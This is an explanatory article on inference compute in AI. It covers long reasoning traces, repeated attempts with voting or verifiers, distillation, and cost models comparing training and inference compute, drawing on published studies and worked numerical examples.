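# Inference compute at deployment and during training: long reasoning, tool use and distillation

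## Two uses of inference compute

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, as distinct from the computation that changes the model during training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from using more computation when the models are run.

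A language model that answers a hard mathematics problem immediately may well get it wrong, while the same model may get it right if it first writes 30,000 tokens of working (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The developer can let the model write that much every time a user asks such a question. Alternatively, the developer can have the model write solutions of that length during development to many problems with known answers, discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and train a model on the rest. If the training succeeds, the resulting model can give every later user similar answers with fewer tokens or a smaller network.

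### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To produce text, software splits the user's prompt into tokens and runs them through all the network's layers. This is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the next forward pass. An answer of 30,000 tokens therefore takes about 30,000 forward passes. The compute needed for an answer grows roughly with the number of tokens times the number of parameters that each pass uses.

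The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The important stages for inference compute are pre-training, post-training and deployment.

In pre-training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Pre-training also involves forward passes, but they run over existing text and serve only to compute the next weight adjustment, so by convention they count as training, not inference.

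Post-training refines the base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Human raters can supply the score or, for mathematics and code, a verifier can. A verifier is a program or a second model that judges whether an attempt is correct, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the code against tests. It may check only the end result, or it may check each step, which researchers call process supervision.

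Deployment makes the model available for use, through a chat window or an interface that other companies' software can call. The weights no longer change, and answering a request requires only inference. The amount of inference varies greatly between answers. Reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write a long intermediate text before the final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and companies often hide it from the user.

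*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) formalizes the idea of extra inference. Let f be a model with parameters θ. Ordinary inference applies a fixed procedure to f and an input x at a baseline compute budget c₀. "Test-time scaling" lets the budget c exceed c₀ while θ stays frozen, so any improvement must come from what the model has already learned.

There are several ways to use the larger budget. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the hours the employee then puts into a particular job. The employer can allow more hours, which corresponds to a longer reasoning trace, or give the same job to ten employees and have an eleventh choose the best report, which corresponds to parallel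 attempts with a verifier. A larger budget can also let a model work as an agent, which runs in a loop where it calls tools such as a web browser, reads the results and decides what to do next. Each round uses more tokens.

Models can use very large amounts of inference compute. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica on one task that Ord said his ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes.

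### Paying at every use and paying once

Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effects of the shift towards inference depend on where developers use the extra compute. His fuller report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), defines the two uses. Inference-at-deployment is the computation that serves a request, and a developer scales it by using more compute per request. In inference-during-training, the developer uses additional inference on a task to get a better result than the model would ordinarily give, then trains a model on that result.

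The chips do much the same work in both cases, but the text they generate is used differently. At deployment, it goes to the user or to the next step of the user's task, and the model does not change. During training, developers use it to update the weights of a model that many people may later run.

Ord separated the two because their costs scale differently. A company that provides a 30,000-token trace with every answer pays for those tokens each time, so ten times as many requests cost ten times as much. With inference during training, Ord told 80,000 Hours, "you've just spent it once", so the cost does not grow with the number of users.

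For example, suppose a laboratory runs its model 64 times on each of 10,000 problems, at 30,000 tokens per attempt, generating 19.2 billion tokens in total. Suppose also that a model of the same size, after training on the correct attempts, needs only 3,000 tokens for a question that used to take 30,000. Each use then saves 27,000 tokens, so the laboratory recovers the initial inference after about 711,000 uses, leaving aside the compute used for the training itself. A popular service could reach that number quickly, but a specialised tool that answers a few hundred questions a year never would. The expected amount of use therefore matters as much as the amount of initial inference, and Ord includes it in the formula for lifetime compute in an appendix.

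One advantage of using compute at deployment is that the developer can adjust the amount to the task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler, more intuitive one. With training, the developer has to decide in advance which kinds of problem deserve the compute, and uses it even on kinds that users never ask about.

The usual vocabulary tends to obscure the distinction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, contrasts training-time scaling, which chooses the number of parameters and training tokens under a training budget, with test-time scaling, which uses extra computation after training to answer a particular query. A larger base model takes much more computation up front but improves all future queries, while test-time computation helps only one. This is close to Ord's contrast between compute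 spent once and compute spent at every use. However, the scheme has no obvious place for a model that writes millions of solutions as part of a training programme, because the model is running inference for the purpose of training. "Test-time compute" is an awkward label for the same reason. Ord remarked in the interview that it seems to imply computation at the moment of deployment to a user.

Ord was interested in governance, and expected the two uses to have different consequences for regulation, access and security. He analysed each on its own for clarity, but expected developers to pursue both in practice.

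### How each use feeds the other

A model that reasons better at deployment also writes better training data. Ord suggests that the obstacle to further pre-training may be a shortage of good text in particular, since much of the text on the internet remains unused. If so, developers need the best synthetic data they can get (text that a model writes for use in training), and extra inference can improve it. A developer has a reasoning model generate many proofs and programs, tests them, and adds the best to the training data for the next base model. Ord cautiously cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1.

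The method suits mathematics and programming because a verifier can separate good output from bad. Ord thinks it may extend to less clear-cut work. A developer could generate many essays, edit them intensively, assess them for originality, insight and accuracy, and keep only the best. The same kind of assessment could remove poor documents from the human-written part of the training data. But the assessor is fallible in these cases, and a model trained on the selected essays will learn the assessor's mistakes along with its good judgement.

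Developers can also use the results of compute-intensive inference in post-training, often through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. For reasoning, the training examples are usually the teacher's worked solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which developers may first filter the solutions with exact-match checks on answers or unit tests on code, and then apply ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

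The teacher is usually the larger and more powerful model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires such a teacher to exist already. That is right as long as teacher and student each work at their normal budget. But a model can be better at mathematics with 30,000 tokens than with 1,000, so it can act as teacher to a copy of itself. Raising performance with more inference and the same weights is called amplification. If the student learns to do at the small budget what its teacher could do only at the large one, the developer can amplify the student in turn and repeat the cycle. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and he stresses that nobody knows how much it would improve a language model before the gains ran out.

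Productive use of inference at deployment in turn requires some inference during training. A developer cannot tell just any model to think ten times longer and expect a better answer. In the interview, Ord says that models lose coherence as their traces lengthen unless the developer puts a lot of effort into reinforcement learning to keep them on track. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he accordingly treats reinforcement learning as training a model in more effective reasoning techniques, and lists its computation separately from the computation for inference at deployment.

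### Two boundary cases

Rollouts, the complete attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, count as inference-during-training. Ord's definition refers to using the "resulting data" to train models, which suggests a stored collection of solutions, whereas a developer may use a rollout for a single adjustment of the weights and then discard it. Rollouts still fit the category because the model runs at length, a verifier scores its output, and a model learns from the outcome. The compute required also does not rise with the number of eventual users, which is the property Ord's distinction is based on. If the verifier is itself a language model, the compute it uses to score rollouts belongs in the same category.

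Published figures for "reinforcement-learning compute" normally include the computation that adjusts the weights, so they don't measure inference-during-training alone. The distinction may not matter much legally. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above a certain amount of training computation, and Ord says that inference-during-training counts towards the total.

The other difficult case is the AI agent that works for the laboratory itself, writing code, running experiments or analysing results. Ord's first paper contrasts "external deployment" with a training programme "within the lab", and such an agent fits neither description, because it works inside the company but no model need learn from the text it writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises that developers can deploy a system internally, for their own use, as well as externally. On that basis,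 the agent's work is inference-at-deployment with the laboratory as the user. The company pays for each task, and twice as many tasks cost about twice as much. The work may well lead to a better successor, through faster training code or a useful experiment, but in the same way as a human engineer's work would.

The classification can change later. If the laboratory keeps records of its agents' work and trains a model on the successful ones, the same tokens have both completed a task and provided a training example. The same is true of conversations with outside users if a company trains on them. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that public knowledge of how companies develop and deploy their most advanced models is limited, especially for systems they use only internally.

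## Cost models: what extra inference buys and when training is cheaper

Two approximations allow a rough comparison between using extra compute once, in training, and using it every time the model runs. Pre-training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Running the finished model takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, credit both approximations to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's quality to its size and its training data.

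A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token because it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6N per training token.

### Lifetime compute

Over its life, a model uses roughly

lifetime compute = 6ND + P + 2NT

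where P is the post-training compute and T is the number of tokens the model processes for its users. P has the same two ingredients as the rest: 2N for each token that the model generates during training, and 6N for each token that it then learns from.

N appears in every term of the sum, so doubling N while leaving D unchanged doubles the compute for pre-training and for every answer afterwards. Longer answers raise only T. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run the model. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the compute for a single forward pass is usually close to the square root of the compute for the whole training run. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training and uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP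 for a forward pass.

Pre-training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so three billion such answers use as much compute as the pre-training run. The number of answers doesn't depend on the model's size. Pre-training takes 6ND FLOP and inference takes 2NT, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of generated tokens, so the two are equal when T is three times D, whatever the value of N. If 300 million people each asked one question a day, they would reach three billion answers in ten days.

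These are counts of arithmetic operations, but an operation can cost more during generation than during training. The model generates its tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues cite utilisation as low as 1% of the chips' capacity during generation, against 40–60% in training. Their cost model assumes 1% and 50%, so each operation takes fifty times as much chip time in generation as in training. On those figures, 60 million answers would cost as much as the training run in the example, instead of three billion. This is an extreme case, since the 1% applies to small batches of requests, and developers can also reduce the cost of running a finished model by using less precise arithmetic.

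The 2N figure holds only for fairly short texts, because the compute per token increases with the amount of preceding text. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must be the number of active parameters.

### Distilling the example model

Suppose many users ask the same kind of question, such as contest mathematics problems. The developer uses a teacher model to generate 800,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, which takes 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a student with 10¹⁰ parameters on two passes through these traces takes about another 10²¹ FLOP. The total is less than 1/2,000 of the teacher's pre-training compute.

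The student uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of the same length, a tenth of what the teacher uses. This saves 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so the total savings equal the initial compute after about 1.4 million answers.

The most important assumption here is that the student is as good as the teacher on those questions, which only experiments can settle. The calculation also assumes that a suitable small model already exists, that every trace is usable, and that the student needs no more tokens than the teacher. Relaxing one assumption at a time gives the following:

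| Change | Initial compute (FLOP) | Saving per answer (FLOP) | Answers needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million |
| The verifier rejects three traces out of four | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 million |
| The student needs five times as many tokens | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 million |
| The student fails one question in five and the teacher redoes it | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 million |
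| The developer must first pre-train the student on 10¹³ tokens | 6.0 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 335 million |

Most of these changes matter less than one might expect. The exception is pre-training, which a developer would hardly pay for to serve one kind of question, but which makes sense if the small model will have many uses. A student that needs ten times as many tokens as its teacher costs exactly as much per answer, so the saving disappears. Low chip utilisation during generation barely affects the result, because it raises the cost of the traces and the value of each later saving in the same proportion.

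### Measured exchange rates

In this example, distillation makes answers cheaper without changing their quality. A developer that wants better answers needs to know how much additional training would have the same effect as a given increase in inference.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect their own two sides. He used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network by having it play against itself. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to judge possible continuations, and the network then learns from the stronger play that results. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He had the snapshots play one another, 1,024 games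 per pair, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A program that plays perfectly on these boards fixed the top of the scale.

All the networks had trained with a search of 64 nodes, or positions, per move. Jones then took snapshots of the networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 node to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut the search by a factor of about 15 and get the same rating. A tenfold increase in search therefore had about the same effect as a sevenfold increase in training compute.

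He had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, because search during play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might come up. He was surprised that the two traded off at such similar rates. The absolute amounts are very different, however. Searching 64 nodes with a network large enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board takes around 3 × 10⁷ FLOP, while the largest training runs took about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the search compute by 15 adds very little for one move, but a player that makes billions of moves needs that extra compute for each of them.

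Villalobos and Atkinson looked for similar trades in other techniques. For each one they estimated the largest range over which it is possible to exchange training for inference at a rate better than six to one. The ranges are in orders of magnitude:

| Technique | Training | Inference | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model with more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | Language models |
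| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Hex |
| Pruning (removing the least important weights and retraining) | about 1 | about 1 | Image models |
| Repeated attempts, all of them checked | 3 | 6 | Programming problems |
| Repeated attempts, only a few of them checked | 1 | 1.45 | Programming problems |

They estimated that, for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or that split into easier parts, they thought two to three orders of magnitude more inference could replace about two of training. They expected much larger savings only where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, as with computer programs and formal proofs. They had low confidence even in that, because they had extended their curve to twice the range of the data.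 They had no usable measurements for chain of thought, which users then mostly just switched on or off. Today's reasoning models rely mainly on chain of thought, but the best-known exchange rates between training and inference come from other methods.

Ord turned these results into a rule of thumb. He read the two studies as showing that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training, and suggested the formula

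effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), or nearly 10²⁷.

More recent data give a similar slope, though the estimate is not very secure. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grouped public benchmark runs by training compute and number of tokens used. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, so each order of magnitude of inference replaces about 0.71 of training. His example gives a lower inference requirement, closer to Jones's result. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult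 science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300, a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. He also counts tokens rather than FLOP, and a token from a smaller model takes less compute. And since he compares different models, some of the difference may come from better training methods.

### When a larger model pays

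If the model in the example writes 100,000 tokens per answer, ten times as many as before, each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. By the rule of 0.7, the model should then perform as though its pre-training had used about five times (10^0.7) as much compute.

Alternatively, the developer can pre-train a better model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer increases the parameters and the data by the same factor, this model has about 2.2 × 10¹¹ parameters and uses 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens. After about 1.5 billion answers, the inference compute saved equals the additional training compute.

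This is only true if every question needs the better answer. On easy questions, the original model with 10,000 tokens would have been good enough, and the larger model costs more than twice as much. If the developer uses one model for all questions and fewer than about one in seven are hard, the larger model never becomes cheaper overall, however many people use it.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the best split of total compute for a developer whose questions are all of one kind. Suppose that performance stays the same when the developer cuts training compute by β orders of magnitude and raises inference compute by α orders of magnitude. Total compute is lowest when a small step in either direction leaves it unchanged, which happens when α times the inference compute equals β times the training compute. Training's share is therefore α/(α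 + β), which is half for a one-for-one exchange, 58% with Ruiloba Portilla's ratio of 1.4, and 54% with Jones's factor of 15.

A developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference is thus far from the optimum. At the one-for-one rate, it could spend 10 units on each and give users the same quality for 20 units instead of 101. In the running example, spending on training and inference is equal at three billion answers. A developer that expects far more use than that should train more heavily and have the model write less per answer.

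Actual compute use may have been near this balance at one point. Epoch AI cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training takes three times as much compute per token as generation, so training and inference used compute of the same order of magnitude. The comparison is crude because it treats all the generated tokens as the output of one model.

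### Why the slopes end in plateaus

The exchange rate between training and inference compute is the slope of a curve over the measured range. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, that range often spans a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it in either direction.

In Hex, training can replace search only up to a point, because a player must search at least one position. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's analysis and found that the rate at which one replaces the other also changes with the level of play. For weak players, it took slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search to replace one of training. Near perfect play the relation almost reversed, with 1.6 orders of magnitude of training replacing only 1.1 of search, because larger networks alone could not play perfectly. At perfect play, training and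 search could no longer be traded for each other.

With language models, the difficulty of choosing among attempts often limits the gains from extra inference. If a developer can check only ten of a thousand candidate programs, it needs a filter to select the ten, and the filter makes mistakes. Villalobos and Atkinson found that additional attempts eventually stop helping in that situation. More reasoning also helps little when a question depends on a fact the model never learned, and they excluded such tasks from their general estimate.

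Slopes can differ widely between tasks, even for the same pair of models. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional reasoning as the smaller one on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. A single number such as 0.7 averages over differences of this size.

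This matters for Ord's example, which applies the slope across four orders of magnitude of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, unless checking takes little compute. Ord noted that many techniques plateau, but argued that laboratories were pushing those plateaus back. He pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. However, the two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not show how far either could have scaled on its own.

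In the corresponding passages of the October 2025 version, Ord replaced the formula with the claims that ten times as much inference "can" match 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, and that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. He kept the example of the 10²⁴ model. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every half-year of releases he examined, although the number of tokens models could use before levelling off generally increased. He thinks the plateaus weaken Ord's example somewhat. The rule seems reasonable for a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred on reasoning tasks, but applying it beyond that requires evidence for the particular model and task.

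### Training a model for repeated attempts

So far the model's size has been given. A developer that knows how people will use a model can choose the size accordingly. The usual starting point is the "Chinchilla" law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text, and E is the part that no amount of scaling removes. The second term falls as the model gets larger and the third as it sees more data. (The exponents are unrelated to the α and β in Epoch AI's derivation.) As training compute grows, L stays lowest if parameters and data increase at about the same rate, which in practice means around 20 tokens per parameter.

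Sardana and colleagues kept L fixed and looked for the N and D that minimise 6ND plus the compute for inference. A smaller model uses less compute for each inference token, so when heavy use is expected, total compute is lowest with a smaller model trained on more data, a practice researchers call overtraining. A developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects two trillion tokens of use can reduce total compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B much more, using 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

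To test such extreme ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The models kept improving, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest size. But they improved more slowly than a curve fitted at ordinary ratios predicts, so the standard formula overestimates the benefit of overtraining.

In that analysis, more use means more requests, each of which gets a single answer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, let the model make k attempts at each question and counted a success if any of them was correct. Researchers call this measure pass@k. The paper's "Train-to-Test" law adds a fourth term for the number of attempts:

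L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average negative logarithm of pass@k. The developer has separate compute budgets of 6ND for training and 2Nk for inference, where 2Nk is the compute used per answer token across k attempts.

With both budgets fixed, a larger model is trained on less data and makes fewer attempts. As N rises, the second term of the formula falls, but the third and fourth rise. Chinchilla balances only the second and third. Adding the fourth lowers the best N, and the training compute this frees goes into more data. A smaller model does worse on each attempt, but under this law its extra attempts more than make up for that.

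The paper also has a second method, which predicts pass@k directly. The average success rate is not enough for this prediction. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the others, it stays at 50% after ten attempts, whereas a model with a 50% chance on every question would reach 99.9%. Roberts and colleagues therefore estimated how success rates vary across questions, using a Beta distribution whose shape depends on the model's loss. Both methods imply that developers should overtrain heavily, the second even more than the first.

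Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study with more usual ratios of data to parameters, and the team trained the other 21 with far more data per parameter. To test the laws, they fitted them to the 85 models and predicted the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The first law had a relative error of 2.8% and the second 8.4%, and both laws' predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

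They also compared the models on equal budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ for inference. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, succeeded on 49.9% of questions. The best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million, succeeded on 27.3%. The budgets imply that the smaller model had seen about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts, while the larger one had seen about 20 tokens per parameter and could make two attempts. The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, although some scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on the science questions of ARC-Easy.

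The advantage remained after fine-tuning on each of the three tasks the team tested. The recommended amount of overtraining was slightly smaller with fine-tuning, which agrees with earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

These results are hard to apply directly to a commercial model. All the test models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues extrapolated their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, several hundred thousand times the largest training budget in the experiments. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even when nothing can identify which one. A user who receives 27 answers without a verifier may be worse off than one who receives two. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review of this literature, accepts that the argument holds for the measure used in the experiments, but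 finds no exponent that holds across studies and no balance between model size and inference that is best for every purpose.

Another limit is the supply of text. In the running example, the developer could use the same 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 10¹⁰ parameters, which could make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. Training it would take 10¹⁴ tokens, almost seven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Sardana and colleagues say they assume that data is plentiful and compute is scarce. If good text is scarce, as Ord suspects, developers would have to repeat what they have or generate more, and the compute used to generate it should be counted too.

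## Experiments on longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The cost models count the extra tokens a developer pays for, but the benefit of those tokens depends on how the language model uses them. Without outside tools, it can write one longer solution, or it can write several, from which a vote or a verifier selects one.

### How the methods work

A longer reasoning trace adds compute sequentially. The model generates each new token based on all the previous ones, so it can notice a mistake and correct it. This takes time, and the whole trace must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

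Independent attempts add compute in parallel, but none of them can use what another has worked out. They produce different solutions to the same question because the software picks tokens partly at random.

The system then has to choose among the attempts. A majority vote selects the most common final answer. This works for numerical and multiple-choice answers, but not for essays or programs, where two good attempts are almost never identical. Alternatively, a verifier can examine every attempt. Some verifiers accept or reject each one, as a proof checker does. Others score each attempt, and the system selects the highest-scoring of N attempts, a method called best-of-N. The scorer is often a reward model, a neural network trained to predict whether a solution is correct.

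Tree search uses such scores before any solution is complete. In a beam search with 16 candidates, for example, the model writes 16 possible first steps, a process reward model (one that scores individual steps) rates them, and the software keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, for 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished. In lookahead search, the model also writes a few steps beyond each candidate before the reward model scores it, so every choice takes more compute.

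### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance of 50 failures is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, so pass@50 is 92.3%.

A benchmark average behaves differently because questions vary in difficulty, so Roberts and colleagues had to model that variation. If a model averages 5% because it has a 10% chance of solving each question in one half of the benchmark and a 0.01% chance in the other half, 50 attempts per question raise its score only to about 50%.

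The spread of difficulty also changes the shape of the curve relating success to the number of attempts. On a single question, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a benchmark average can instead follow a power law, which is much slower, because many benchmarks include a long tail of questions that the model almost never solves. With ten times as many attempts, the model can solve some more of those questions.

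Coverage is the share of a benchmark's questions for which at least one attempt is correct. High coverage alone can mean very little. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random reaches 99.995% coverage with 10,000 guesses per question, but its user can't tell which guess is correct.

### Repeated attempts and the choice among them

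In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They generated n attempts at each problem and counted the c correct ones. The share of groups of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt is then 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives a steadier estimate than running k attempts once.

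Coverage rose on all five of their main tasks, sometimes from almost nothing:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (repairing real software) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

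The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in the models' training data. Where coverage rose, its logarithm usually followed a power law in the number of attempts.

Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The better model size depended on the task. With equal inference compute, Llama-3-8B had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B on MATH, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

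The 56% score on SWE-bench Lite was 13 percentage points above that of the best single-attempt system at the time, which solved 43%, but it relied on the benchmark's own grading tests to select a solution from the 250 attempts. A programmer with a new bug has no such tests. The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the problems, where the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next.

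For mathematics problems with no automatic check, Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts. With Llama-3-8B on MATH, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, while the largest gain from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The team also read 105 traces with correct answers to school-level problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to select.

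Majority voting plateaus because, with more attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that this happens even as pass@k approaches 100%. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 1,000 attempts is almost always wrong, which is worse than a single attempt. If the right answer still appears 30% of the time but no wrong answer appears more than 20% of the time, the right answer wins nearly every vote. A reward model can do better than voting, but only to the extent that it ranks correct answers above common wrong ones.

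In newer experiments, the gains from adding votes are steady at first and then shrink. On *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, every doubling from one to 16 votes added roughly the same amount. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) used more votes, on questions from a mix of fields, and found that each doubling still helped, but less than the one before. Its final system therefore gave extra attempts only to questions where the vote was close, and sent some questions to a pair of models.

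### Matching the method to the difficulty

Using the same amount of compute on every question is wasteful. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how the best method for using compute depends on a question's difficulty. They ran Google's PaLM 2-S* model 2,048 times on each of 500 questions from MATH, then sorted the questions by success rate into five equal groups.

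The experiments compared beam search with best-of-N at budgets of up to 256 solutions. The process reward model was trained by having PaLM 2 complete solutions from many intermediate steps and recording how often each step led to a correct answer. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its lead disappeared as the budget grew. On the two easiest groups of questions, a larger beam search lowered accuracy because it found solutions that scored well but were wrong, such as very short ones or ones that ended in repetitive steps. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, and no method helped much on the hardest group. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst for the same compute.

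Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers. Revising in sequence slightly outperformed the same number of independent attempts, but the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a vote or verifier was still needed to choose among the versions. Spending all the compute on revisions worked best for easy questions, while several independent starts, each followed by revisions, worked best for hard ones, probably because a revision rarely fixes a solution with the wrong basic approach.

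Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for instance 64 solutions instead of 256. This comparison excludes the compute needed to measure difficulty. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 solutions per question for that, eight times their largest budget for answering it, and they leave finding a method that needs less compute to later work.

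They then asked whether extra inference could replace a larger model. If pre-training the small model takes X FLOP and all its later inference takes Y, a model with 14 times as many parameters takes 14(X + Y). For the same total, the small model can use 14Y + 13X on inference. The increase per question depends on how much the model will be used. If it generates 16% as many tokens as it was trained on, it can use about 258 times as much inference per question. If it generates 22 times as many tokens as it was trained on, it can use about 16 times as much.

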